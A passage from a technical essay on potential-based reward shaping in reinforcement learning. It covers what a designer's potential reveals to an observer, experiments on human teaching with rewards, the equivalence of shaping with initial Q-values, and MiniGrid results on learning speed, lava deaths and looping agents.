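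Under this model, the potential is evidence about the designer's value estimates, but it can't be used to tell a penalty in state 2 from a low chance of leaving that state, because both lead to the same V.

### Designing rewards for speed

Devidze's doctoral thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), treats reward design as an optimisation problem in which a teacher picks the reward that maximises informativeness, a measure of how much the reward speeds up learning. The choice can depend on the original reward, the policy the teacher wants and the learner's current policy. Potential-based shaping with V* reaches the maximum informativeness under this measure.

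In the thesis's first method, ExpRD, the teacher knows the optimal policies and values of the original task. An observer who knew this, and knew that the teacher had used V* as a potential, would know the teacher's values, including their scale. Knowing only that the teacher had maximised speed would not be enough if several potentials gave the same speed, as in the corridor.

Devidze also wants ExpRD's rewards to be easy for people to understand, but shaping with V* gives non-zero rewards in most states. ExpRD therefore maximises informativeness while limiting the number of states with non-zero rewards. A zero may reflect only that limit, so an observer should not infer that the teacher considers all actions in that state equally good.

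Another method, ExpAdaRD, adjusts the reward as the learner's policy changes. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows the rewards ExpAdaRD gives three learners with different starting policies in a task where an agent must pick up a key before going to the goal. Each reward depends on both the goal and what the learner still does wrong. An observer who assumed the reward depended only on the teacher's aims could mistake a correction of the learner for a change of objective.

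### What else the designer could have chosen

Inverse reward design is a special case of Jeon and colleagues' reward-rational choice model, which requires the set of options from which a person chose and a "grounding function" that maps each option to robot behaviour. In inverse reward design, the options are rewards, and the grounding function maps each reward to the robot's predicted behaviour.

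Jeon and colleagues warn that when the set of options a person chose from isn't written down, an observer may get it wrong and draw worse conclusions about the reward. The same problem arises when an observer interprets a potential. Suppose the designer of a maze bases the potential on the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring the walls. If the designer could equally well have used any potential, this choice suggests that they didn't know about the walls. But if they considered only multiples of the straight-line distance because it is easy to compute, the observer learns nothing from the choice about what they knew.

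The same model can interpret reward and punishment as comments on behaviour. A person chooses between +1 and −1, and +1 means that the robot's trajectory was better than the one the person expected. The probability of choosing +1 is

exp(β r(ξ_robot)) / [exp(β r(ξ_robot)) + exp(β r(ξ_expected))].

If the robot's trajectory is worth 0.9, the person expected 0.5, and β is 5, the probability is 0.88.

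Shaping rewards do not fit this interpretation well. With the mistaken corridor potential, the shaping reward for entering the goal is −1, although the designer wants the learner to enter the goal. The reward is negative only because it subtracts the potential of state 4. An observer therefore needs to know whether the designer meant each reward as a comment on the action or as part of a total for the learner to maximise.

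### Do people use rewards to communicate?

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) studied whether people training someone else use rewards as reinforcement or to communicate which actions are correct. Their test used the kind of loop that potential-based shaping makes harmless, in which a learner can keep collecting reward by repeating the same steps. A teacher who praises every correct step may create such a loop, but it matters only if the learner maximises reward instead of taking praise to mean "correct".

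Participants trained a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog had to follow a path from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right and stay out of a garden. After each move, participants set a slider that ran from an uncomfortable shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

In the first experiment, 39 participants saw 24 separate moves, each by a different dog. They also said whether a dog would prefer certain combinations of rewards and punishments to nothing, so the experimenters could tell which loops each participant would expect a dog to like. Feedback from 36 of them created at least one such loop. One six-step loop, up the path and back through the garden, had an average total of +1.20. Without discounting, shaping rewards around a loop add up to zero, so no potential could have produced this average feedback.

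The feedback mostly followed one of two patterns. Fifteen participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any move onto the path, even away from the house, and punished moves into the garden. Like a potential, the second pattern assigns values to states, but these participants rewarded the state itself instead of the change in value from the previous one. A dog could therefore collect rewards by walking back and forth on the path. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the same participants, found only one person whose feedback suited a learner that maximises reward.

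The type of reward made little difference. In a repeat with 80 people, half could use only physical rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and shocks, and half could use only praise and scolding. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of 40 people in the first group and 35 of 40 in the second.

Other experiments followed a single dog over several days. The dog's moves were fixed in advance, but participants believed they were training it. In one version, 37 people still gave the six-step loop an average total reward of +0.67 on the eighth and last day, after the dog had behaved perfectly for two days. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. The average total was then 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero, although participants still rewarded the correct steps along the path.

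These results do not prove that participants intended the loops as communication. Participants may not have noticed the loops, since the questions about the dog's preferences did not cover routes. Rewards also fell over time, which suggests that some teachers try to wean the learner off them. In a third set of experiments, participants trained learners that actually responded to their feedback, including some that maximised reward and could exploit a loop. Ho and colleagues report a strong bias towards communication across all three sets.

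Similarly, the Pursuit students in Rosenfeld and colleagues' study rewarded moves towards the prey and discouraged all others. An observer should be especially cautious about interpreting such hand-written rewards as differences in potential. But a designer who deliberately uses the formula γΦ(s') − Φ(s) expects the learner to add the rewards up.

Policy invariance does not protect a learner that treats rewards as communication. Ho and colleagues describe such a learner, which estimates how likely the feedback would be under each policy the teacher might want. In the simplest version, it expects positive feedback for correct actions and negative feedback for incorrect ones. Suppose the designer shapes the corridor's rewards with a potential of 5 in state 2 and zero elsewhere. Moving left from state 3 then earns 4.5, so this learner concludes that left is correct. A learner that maximises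 its total reward would still go right.

Some learning algorithms also account for the teacher's habits. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) developed two that interpret human feedback as communication and allow for different training strategies, because some trainers convey information by giving no feedback. If such an algorithm assumed the wrong strategy, it could interpret a zero shaping reward as a message the designer never intended.

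### When the potential becomes the objective

The medical system *medR* uses potentials to describe good care. Its reward looks like potential-based shaping, but has no separate task reward:

R = γΦ(s_{t+1}, t+1) − Φ(s_t, t) − λC(a_t).

C is the penalty for a treatment, such as a high dose, and λ is the penalty's weight. The potential Φ is a weighted sum of scores for measurements such as heart rate. Older measurements count for less, and another factor lowers Φ as the patient's stay gets longer.

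Adding up the rewards shows what this formula asks the learner to do. If a record ends after T steps, the changes in potential cancel as usual, leaving a total of

γᵀΦ(s_T, T) − Φ(s₀, 0) − λ Σ γᵗC(a_t).

The starting potential does not depend on the treatment, so if the final potential were zero, as policy invariance requires, the best policy would be to treat patients as little as possible. The potential can represent an aim only if the final state keeps its potential. The learner is then rewarded for the patient's health at the end of the record, minus the cost of treatment.

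A patient's health between the starting and final states does not affect the total, so two patients with the same starting state, final state, length of stay and treatment costs have the same total even if one was much sicker in the meantime. The factor for long stays affects the total only through the final potential, by making a healthy final state worth more if the patient reaches it sooner.

Inverse reward design can learn something from such a potential, because changing the final values changes the best behaviour. But it is less clear whose objective an observer would learn. A language model selects the measurements, clinicians check the selection, and the language model then writes several candidate reward functions. An algorithm compares these candidates on patient records and looks for a balance between three criteria:

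- The total reward should be higher for patients who survive and whose organ function remains close to its level on admission.
- It should be lower when measurements are out of date.
- It should be higher when patients improve with little treatment.

Survival thus helps determine which reward the system uses, although death and survival do not appear in the reward itself. *medR* explicitly adopts Singh, Lewis and Barto's distinction between reward and fitness. An observer who knew how the reward was selected could infer that survival matters to the designers, but the formula alone shows health scores and treatment costs.

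The selection also differs from the one assumed in inverse reward design, because it tests whether a reward agrees with outcomes in existing records, not how patients fare under a policy trained on it. The paper reports that its policies scored 77.3% better than clinicians in sepsis treatment, 66.7% better in ventilation and 60.3% better in kidney replacement therapy. However, those scores are estimated from past records using a reward written by another language model, so they do not show that the potentials lead to better care.

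### Which learners could make these inferences

Most reinforcement learners cannot make any of these inferences, because their update rules do not refer to a designer. A Q-learner changes its estimate after each step by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R' + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)],

where α sets the size of the change. The rule uses R' only as a number. A reward of 0.51 for moving from state 2 to state 3 changes the estimate by the same amount whether the designer thought carefully about the potential or drew it at random.

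A learner that performs inverse reward design needs much more: a description of the training environment, the rewards the designer could have written, the behaviour the designer expected from each, and a prior over objectives. It also needs a lot of computation, because calculating Z exactly means solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used approximations even in small grids.

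A language model may know what reward shaping is from the text it was trained on, and so have the concepts it needs to model its designer. But when designers train it further by reinforcement learning, the rewards normally change its weights without appearing in the text it reads. Unless someone shows it the rewards or describes them, it would have to infer them from how training changed it. If training had reached the optimal policy, the model could not infer from that policy alone which potential the designer had used.

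## How the potential affects behaviour during learning

Learners with different potentials have the same optimal policy, but they may explore very differently before they find it. Shaping rewards change which actions look good after a few tries, and therefore which states the learner visits next. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) showed that a Q-learner that receives shaping rewards behaves exactly like one that receives none but starts with its Q-values raised by the potential.

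### Shaping as a starting estimate

The proof compares two Q-learners. Learner A receives the shaped reward and starts with the Q-values Q₀(s, a). Learner B receives only the task reward and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Both learn from the same experiences with the same learning rate α.

Let ΔQ(s, a) be the total change in an estimate since the start. It is zero for both learners at first. Assume that their changes have been equal up to some step, on which they move from s to s'. Learner B then corrects its estimate in proportion to the error

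R + γ max [Q₀(s', a') + Φ(s') + ΔQ(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − ΔQ(s, a).

Φ(s') is the same for all actions a', so we can take it out of the maximum:

R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s', a') + ΔQ(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − ΔQ(s, a).

This is learner A's error, because γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is the shaping reward. Both learners therefore make the same correction, and by induction their changes stay equal on all later steps.

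The corridor with the mistaken potentials of 0.27, 0.30, 0.90 and 1.00 shows this. Let α be 0.5 and learner A start with Q-values of zero. Both learners move right from state 2, and later from state 1.

| Move | Error for A | Error for B | New estimate for A | New estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0.51 + 0 − 0 = 0.51 | 0.9 × 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.51 | 0.255 | 0.555 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.255 − 0 = 0.23 | 0.9 × 0.555 − 0.27 = 0.23 | 0.115 | 0.385 |

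The two estimates for state 2 differ by 0.30 and those for state 1 by 0.27, which are the potentials of these states. The gap is the same for every action in a state, so the differences between actions' estimates are the same for both learners. Wiewiora calls a policy advantage-based if its choice probabilities depend only on these differences. Examples are the greedy policy, ε-greedy (which is greedy except for occasional random actions) and softmax, which gives actions with higher estimates a higher probability. With any of these policies, one learner is as likely as the other to take a given action next.

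The potential thus acts as an initial estimate of value. Learner B starts with an estimate of 0.30 for state 2 and revises it with experience. Learner A behaves as if it had started with the same estimate, although it was given no estimate of any state's value.

A learner that starts with too high a value for a state tends to go there and correct the estimate, while one that starts with too low a value may stay away. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a goal, the time needed to find the goal may grow exponentially with the numbers of states and actions if the starting values are below the optimal ones. If they are above the optimal ones and the task is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially.

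Too much optimism also wastes time. Φ = V* failed with initial Q-values of 1 in Müller and Kudenko's grid because the learner was in effect starting from V* + 1.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) proves a bound on regret (the total return lost during learning) for optimistic potentials, which are at least V* in every state, provided they are no higher than the number of steps in an episode. That limit is the highest possible return if each reward is at most 1. For a set of clearly inferior actions, the regret bound grows with the fifth power of the episode length instead of the sixth. The learner also uses the potential to cap its value estimates and set an exploration bonus, so the improvement does not come from shaping rewards alone.

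### Neural networks and policy gradients

Wiewiora proved the equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values for Q-learning with a table of values, and stated that it extends to related methods such as Sarsa. For tasks with discrete states, he recommended raising the initial Q-values instead of adding shaping rewards. Müller and Kudenko note that a potential that changes during training has no equivalent set of initial values, although policy invariance still holds.

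Training a neural network on one state also changes its estimates for others, because the network does not store a separate estimate for each state. Müller and Kudenko point out that the Q-values of unvisited states can change at any time. A network that starts with Φ as its estimate may therefore lose that estimate for a state before the learner first reaches it, whereas a shaping reward still has its full size on the first visit.

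We can preserve the equivalence by keeping the potential outside the network. Learner B then estimates each Q-value as the network's output plus Φ(s), and the potential terms cancel as in Wiewiora's proof. Since training does not change Φ, the two networks make the same updates if they start with the same weights.

Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, usually changes an action's probability in proportion to the return that followed it. If the run ends in a terminal state, shaping lowers the return from a state s by Φ(s), whichever action was taken. Subtracting a number that depends only on the state changes the noise in the updates but not their average. A potential can therefore make REINFORCE learn faster or slower, but it does not push the policy in any particular direction.

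Many current algorithms combine the two approaches by adding a critic, a network that estimates values. Until the critic's estimates are accurate, the potential can affect which actions such an algorithm favours.

### Two crossings in MiniGrid

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured these effects in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, using PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm with a critic. Their agents had to cross a small grid to a goal in the opposite corner. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening blocks the way. In LavaCrossing, a line of lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal earns a reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on how quickly the agent gets there. The layout changes every episode, and the agent has no memory, so it must act on its current 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 view alone.

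Khabibullaev and Dandekar mainly compared the shortest-path potential described earlier with one based on the straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores walls and lava. Both potentials equal −1 at the start and rise towards zero at the goal. The experiments comprised 160 runs of 3 million steps each, ten for each combination of task, view and reward. They registered most of the comparisons in advance.

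The next table shows the area under the success curve, which is roughly the average success rate over the whole of training.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

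In LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential helped, but the straight-line potential made no detectable difference. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no shaping was only just significant with the 7 × 7 view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons), but the evidence was stronger with the 5 × 5 view (p = 0.007).

In LavaCrossing, agents trained without shaping soon learned to avoid the lava, but many never found the opening in it and ran out of time. With the 7 × 7 view, 23% of final test episodes under the straight-line potential timed out before the agent crossed, compared with 6% under the shortest-path potential, which leads agents through the opening.

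In SimpleCrossing, the unshaped agents already did well, so shaping could improve little. With the 5 × 5 view, the straight-line potential slowed learning significantly (p = 0.002). The shortest-path potential had an even lower average, but its results varied so much between runs that the difference was not significant.

### Why stepping into lava earned a reward

Shaping increased early deaths. In the first 500,000 steps with the 7 × 7 view, 23% of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 29% with the shortest-path potential and 53% with the straight-line potential. With the 5 × 5 view, the figures were 19%, 43% and 58%. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted an increase but treat the measurements as exploratory.

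This prediction follows from the rule that terminal states have a potential of zero. Both potentials are negative everywhere else, so stepping from s into lava gives a shaping reward of 0 − Φ(s), which is positive. Halfway to the goal under the straight-line potential, stepping into lava gives 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives only about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal. The two outcomes differ only in task reward, so entering lava is never optimal.

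Wiewiora's theorem does not cover PPO, but it suggests an explanation for the deaths. An unshaped learner whose initial value estimates were these potentials would expect a negative return from every state and zero once the episode ended, so ending the episode in any way would look like an improvement. The task never gives a negative reward, so no state actually has a negative optimal value.

For PPO, we can calculate how strong this effect is at the start. PPO judges an action by a sum in which each later step counts γλ times as much as the one before, where λ is a setting (0.95 in these experiments). If the critic's estimates are still zero, the shaping rewards after leaving state s₀ contribute

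−Φ(s₀) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(s₁) + γλΦ(s₂) + (γλ)²Φ(s₃) + …].

The first term is the same for all actions, but the rest depends on where the agent goes. With γ = 0.99, an agent that wanders for a long time among states with a potential of −0.5 gets about −0.42 from the second term, while one that immediately steps into lava gets zero. Dying therefore looks better than wandering by 0.42, before rewards are normalised in the experiments.

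The benefit of shaping disappears as the critic learns. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if the critic estimates V − Φ, where V is the unshaped value and Φ is the potential, its temporal-difference errors are the same as those of an unshaped critic that estimates V. PPO then computes the same advantage estimates with and without shaping. In their experiments this holds only approximately, because the software rescales the rewards.

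One experiment lowered the straight-line potential by about 0.12 in cells next to lava to try to discourage deaths. An agent then loses reward when it enters such a cell but gets it back when it leaves, even if it leaves by stepping into the lava. The early death rate was 56%, and the change had no detectable effect on learning speed. The opening is in line with the lava, so the lower potential also discourages the only safe crossing. A designer's aversion to lava cannot appear in the potential of the lava itself, which has to be zero.

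### Runs that got stuck in loops

In SimpleCrossing with the 5 × 5 view, three of the ten runs that used the shortest-path potential never learned the task. Nearly all their training episodes lasted the full 324 steps, and in tests the agents repeated the same movements until time ran out. All ten runs with the 7 × 7 view learned the task.

One possible cause is what Khabibullaev and Dandekar call the per-step term, (γ − 1)Φ(s'), a small bonus that the agent earns even for turning on the spot. At the starting distance, it adds up to 3.24 over 324 steps, compared with about 0.1 for a successful episode of 20 steps. Discounting over the whole episode cancels this advantage almost completely, but PPO learns from shorter sums of rewards. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out collected 2.5 to 2.8 in undiscounted reward, more than the roughly 2.1 collected by episodes that reached the goal.

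To test this explanation, they added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which turns the per-step bonus into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, while none of the unshaped runs did, so the per-step term cannot be the whole cause. They suggest that the critic may be unable to learn V − Φ from such a small view, or that rescaling the rewards may be responsible, but they tested neither idea.

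The shift also lowers the reward for the last step into the goal. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten shifted runs were still succeeding in fewer than 5% of training episodes, compared with three of the ten original runs.

Agents failed more completely with a bonus that did not come from a potential, which rewarded every increase in the straight-line potential but did not penalise decreases. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned either task, and the agents looped in almost every test episode. Moving back and forth between two cells takes six actions, including the turns. Repeating this forever has a discounted value of up to about 2, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1. These agents were therefore learning the behaviour that was worth more, whereas agents that looped under the shortest-path potential had failed to learn the optimal policy, which shaping had left unchanged.

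### Information the learner cannot observe

The shortest-path potential gives the agent information about walls it cannot see. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the straight-line potential also uses hidden information, the agent's position on the full map. They compare this to methods that give the critic extra information during training. In their experiments, however, the critic receives only the same small view as the policy and has to predict the effects of the hidden information from it.

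A smaller view makes the extra information more useful but also harder to predict. The experiments tested whether shaping helped agents more with the 5 × 5 view by measuring how many steps they needed from the crossing to the goal. None of the four comparisons showed a clear difference. No experiment gave the path length directly to the critic, so the results cannot separate the value of the information from the effect of shaping.

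The agents could not have memorised a map from the rewards, because the layout changed every episode and they had no memory. The hidden information could only help them learn general habits, such as heading for an opening when one comes into view.

Hidden information can also make a potential misleading. Li and colleagues studied grids in which wind may push the learner into lava. They calculated potentials from records of demonstrators. One demonstrator could sense the wind and took a risky route only when the air was still. The records did not show the wind, so the risky route looked good. Learners that could not sense the wind learned more slowly with these potentials because they kept trying that route.

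In a second example, values estimated from such records even put two states in the wrong order. A walking robot's optimal value is 5.0 when it is unstable and 5.5 when it is stable. Standard methods applied to one poor demonstrator's records give −23 and −42, so a potential based on these estimates would penalise the robot for becoming stable. Li and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound on what a learner without the hidden information could achieve. Here the bounds are 9.0 and 9.5, which are far too high but in the right order.

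The risky route in the wind is good only for an agent that can sense when to take it, whereas the path through the opening in MiniGrid is good whether or not the agent can see the whole map.

### How accurate a potential has to be

The total error of a potential is a poor guide to its usefulness. In the corridor, the rough guesses of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have a total absolute error of 0.44, while swapping the correct values of states 3 and 4 gives a total of only 0.2. Yet only the swapped potential misleads a learner that compares immediate rewards.

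*SUAF* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for its method of estimating advantages. It derives a condition under which shaping reduces the estimation error, and finds that a potential's quality depends on the part of its value error that affects the credit given to actions.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* varied the quality of a potential. Its system trains the potential on labels for which of two images shows more progress. For this test, a program with access to the true distances provided the labels, making them wrong at a chosen rate. A simulated robot then learned to open a door, with 20 runs for each rate.

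More accurate labels led to faster learning, with gains starting at about 60% accuracy. When most labels were wrong, the potential steered the robot away from the goal, and early performance tended to be worse than without shaping. The robot still learned the task when every label was wrong. The paper also reports that all the shaped runs outperformed the unshaped ones, perhaps because they explored more. This fits the poor early results only if the badly guided runs caught up later.

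A potential can be more accurate than the labels it is trained on. If 40% of the labels are wrong at random, training on many similar pairs can still produce mostly correct rankings. Results with labels from a real vision language model were similar in individual tasks. In a button-pressing task where 59% of the labels were correct, the robot learned faster than with a reward written by people. In two tasks where the labels were no better than chance, shaping helped only slightly.

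Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite similar evidence from rewards that did not have the exact potential-based form. In a drone experiment by Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), rewards based on the shortest path gave a success rate of 44% at the highest speed, compared with 0% for rewards based on straight-line distance. A potential can also come from the agent's own value estimates, as in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), but Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that this improved learning in some environments and harmed it in others.

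### What early behaviour reveals about the potential

Wiewiora's theorem limits what an observer can infer from a learner's states and actions without seeing its rewards. If the policy is advantage-based, the observer cannot distinguish a shaped learner with initial values Q₀ from an unshaped one with initial values Q₀ + Φ. At best, the observer can determine this sum.

An observer can't infer a state's potential from the learner's first choice there, because Φ(s) adds the same amount to the estimated value of every action. The learner's choices in that state provide evidence about the potential only after it has tried an action and changed that action's estimate.

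In this example, the corridor learner starts with Q-values of zero, uses α = 0.5 and chooses actions by softmax, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q / 0.1). It tries one action in state 2 while all other estimates are still zero. The table shows how likely it is to repeat that action on its next visit to state 2 if no other estimate for that state has changed.

| Action tried in state 2 | No shaping | Φ = V* | Mistaken potential |
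|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 33% | 19% | 27% |
| Stay | 33% | 25% | 30% |
| Right | 33% | 33% | 86% |

A move to the right earns 0.51 under the mistaken potential, which makes that potential easy to recognise. The same move earns zero under both the correct potential and no shaping, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The effect of the correct potential shows only when the learner avoids repeating a bad move.

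An observer who knows the learning rule can infer the shaped reward from these probabilities. After a move to the right under the mistaken potential, the learner is 12.8 times as likely to choose right as either untried action. Solving exp(0.5R' / 0.1) = 12.8 gives a shaped reward of 0.51. If the observer also knows that the task reward is zero, then 0.9Φ(3) − Φ(2) = 0.51, and other moves give further equations. A greedy learner's choices would show only whether each reward had raised or lowered its estimate.

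However, a single learner makes this choice only once under these conditions, so the observer must watch many fresh learners to estimate the probabilities. Distinguishing the 30% probability of staying under the mistaken potential from 33% at two standard errors takes more than 800 learners. Staying is also the move that isolates the level of a single potential. Large differences in potential are therefore much easier to infer from behaviour than its level.

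The potential's level may be easier to see where an episode can end, as the MiniGrid deaths suggest. Frequent early deaths could indicate that the potential is negative near the lava. An observer who mistook the agent for an expert would wrongly conclude that the designer wanted it to enter the lava.

Some inverse reinforcement learning methods allow for an agent that is still learning. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees a sequence of the learner's policies and looks for a reward that explains each update. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), by Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, assumes that the observer sees only states and actions. Its method groups runs from about the same time, trains a copy of the policy on each group, and infers the reward from the changes between copies. The observer must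 know the update rule and the learning rate, which must be small.

An observer who applied such methods to a shaped learner would be trying to estimate the shaped reward, because that reward drives the learner's updates. The observer would still have to separate the potential from the task reward. They would also have to change the version by Sivakumar and colleagues, because it estimates a reward for each next state, but a shaping reward also depends on the current state.

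Psychologists also have to choose starting values when they fit learning models to people's choices. *Disrupted avoidance learning in functional neurological disorder* estimated the starting value of a stimulus that people had already learned to associate with an outcome. In *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors*, people chose between paired stimuli. Starting values of 0.5 for reward pairs and −0.5 for punishment pairs fitted their choices better than zero. Estimating the starting value from the data also fitted well, but not well enough to justify the extra parameter.

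### Why the evidence fades

The equivalent unshaped learner, B, gradually overwrites its starting values. After n updates of a Q-value, the weight of its starting value is (1 − α)ⁿ, which is about 0.5% after 50 updates with α = 0.1. The potentials of neighbouring states affect the estimate for longer, but in the corridor their influence also disappears if the learner keeps trying every action.

The learner's choices eventually depend on the differences between the optimal Q-values in each state, which are the same for every potential. In the softmax example, the learner eventually moves right in state 2 about 60% of the time, whether it began by repeating that move 33% or 86% of the time. The potential remains in the shaped learner's stored values but no longer affects its choices.

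How long the evidence lasts depends on the task. In SimpleCrossing with the 7 × 7 view, the agents' final success rates were between 97% and 100% with either potential or none, so an observer could have learned little about the potential from them. In LavaCrossing with the same view, the rates still differed after 3 million steps, at 76% without shaping, 61% with the straight-line potential and 93% with the shortest-path potential. The runs that got stuck in loops never reached the point at which the potential stops affecting behaviour.

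## What policies, value estimates and returns reveal after training

Policy invariance applies to optimal policies. Training also produces value estimates and records of returns, and an observer who knows the task can fully recover the potential from some of these.

### Why optimal policies disclose nothing

Suppose an observer knows the dynamics, the task reward R and the discount factor, and also knows that the designer added a shaping reward from some potential Φ. The observer then sees the set of optimal policies for the shaped reward, Π*. By the theorem, this set is the same for every Φ, and the observer could already have calculated it from the task. Seeing it is equally likely under every potential, so Bayes' rule gives

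P(Φ | task, Π*) = P(Φ | task).

In other words, the potential and the set of optimal policies are conditionally independent given the task.

The condition matters because a policy can be evidence about the task. Suppose the observer thinks the goal is equally likely to be at either end of the corridor, and that a designer's potential rises towards the goal 90% of the time and towards the other end otherwise. If the observer sees the trained learner go right, the probability that the potential rises to the right goes from 50% to 90%. If the observer had already been told that the goal was on the right, the probability would already be 90%, and the policy would add no information about the potential.

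An observer who knows the dynamics but not the reward faces more ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents that receive a bonus for acting randomly and so take every action with positive probability. They proved that for any such policy and any choice of state values, exactly one reward function of state and action makes the policy optimal with those values.

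They also explain this by counting. The corridor has four states with three actions each, so there are twelve rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only two independent numbers per state, or eight in total. That leaves four numbers undetermined, one for each state's potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends identifiability results of this kind from finite tables to general state and action spaces.

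Cao and colleagues found that optimal policies for the same reward under two different discount factors can determine the reward up to a constant. This is consistent with policy invariance, which holds only for the discount factor used in the shaping formula.

### When several policies are optimal

The potential Φ does not affect which policies are optimal, but a learner usually ends up with only one of them. If there are several, Φ can influence which one it learns.

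Suppose a state s has two equally good routes to the goal, one through x and one through y. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, so both routes are worth 0.9 from s. The designer chooses potentials of 0.5 for s, 0.8 for x and 0.3 for y. Moving to x then gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, and moving to y gives 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.23.

A greedy Q-learner that starts with estimates of zero and breaks ties at random will always settle on x. If it tries x first, the estimate rises and it never tries y. If it tries y first, the estimate falls below zero and it switches to x. Swapping the potentials of x and y would make it always settle on y, and without shaping it would be equally likely to settle on either route. An observer who knows how the learner works and sees it settle on x can therefore rule out the swapped potentials, and should double the odds of the original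 potentials against no shaping.

A learner that keeps trying both routes will eventually estimate the same value for each. If it then chooses between them with equal probability, its policy contains no information about the designer's value estimates. The corridor has only one optimal policy, so this exception does not arise there.

Skalse and colleagues exclude such cases by considering only optimal policies that give every optimal action a positive probability and depend only on which actions are optimal. They point out that without the second condition, someone could encode the whole reward function in the digits of an action's probability. In the example, choosing x with probability 0.508030 would be optimal, and the digits could encode all three potentials.

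### Classifying objects by the changes that leave them the same

Skalse and colleagues developed a general way to compare what different objects, such as a policy or a table of Q-values, reveal about a reward. They treat each object as the output of a function that takes a reward as input. Two rewards belong to the same group if they produce the same output, so even unlimited data about the object cannot distinguish them. The object's invariances are the changes that turn one reward into another in the same group.

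An object that can be computed from another has all of the other's invariances and possibly more. For example, a softmax policy can be computed from Q-values, so it reveals no more about the reward than they do. The potential cancels at an intermediate step, where the state's value is subtracted from its Q-values to give the advantages.

Besides potential-based shaping, two kinds of change matter here:

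- **Redistribution between outcomes** changes the rewards for an action's possible next states but keeps their average the same. It also allows any change to the rewards of impossible transitions.
- **Masking** changes the rewards of some set of transitions arbitrarily, for example those the learner can never reach.

Their theorems concern an unknown reward, but we can also apply them to an unknown potential. If R is known, two candidate potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂ give shaped rewards that differ by shaping with D = Φ₂ − Φ₁. We cannot distinguish the candidates from an object exactly when shaping with D is one of that object's invariances. We derive the last column of the next table this way.

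| Object computed from the shaped reward | Reward changes that leave it the same | What it discloses about Φ if the task is known |
|---|---|---|
| Set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Nothing |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | Shaping, redistribution | Nothing |
| Maximum-entropy policy | Shaping, redistribution | Nothing |
| Q-values | Redistribution | Φ at every state |
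| Returns of full episodes | Shaping with a potential of zero at all start states, masking of unreachable transitions | Φ at the start states |
| Noisy comparisons of full episodes | Shaping with the same potential at all start states, masking of unreachable transitions | Differences in Φ between start states |
| Noisy comparisons of episode fragments | Masking of impossible transitions | The reward on every possible transition, and therefore Φ at every state |

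A Boltzmann-rational policy chooses actions by softmax over the optimal advantages. A maximum-entropy policy maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so its action probabilities also depend on how random its future choices will be. Skalse and colleagues proved that shaping lowers the maximum-entropy policy's "soft" Q-values by Φ(s), just as it lowers ordinary Q-values. Subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state doesn't change the softmax, so shaping changes neither policy.

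If two potentials produced the same Q-values, shaping with their difference D would have to give an average reward of zero for every action in every state. With γ below 1, this happens only if D is zero everywhere, so the Q-values determine Φ. The observer can find Φ by calculating the task's unshaped Q-values and subtracting the shaped ones. This also works for a policy that is not optimal, as long as the observer knows which policy the Q-values describe.

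The comparisons in the last two rows come from a person or program that judges behaviour by its total shaped reward. As in Jeon and colleagues' model of reward and punishment, the probability of preferring an option is proportional to exp(βG), where G is now the option's discounted return and a higher β means fewer mistakes. A human who judged the behaviour by the original task would not reveal the potential this way.

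### Checking the results in the corridor

The next table compares no shaping, the correct potential V* and the mistaken potential of 0.27, 0.30, 0.90 and 1.00. Episodes can start in state 1 or 2, and β is 20 for both the policies and the comparisons. The direct route means always going right.

| Measurement | No shaping | Φ = V* | Mistaken potential |
|---|---|---|---|
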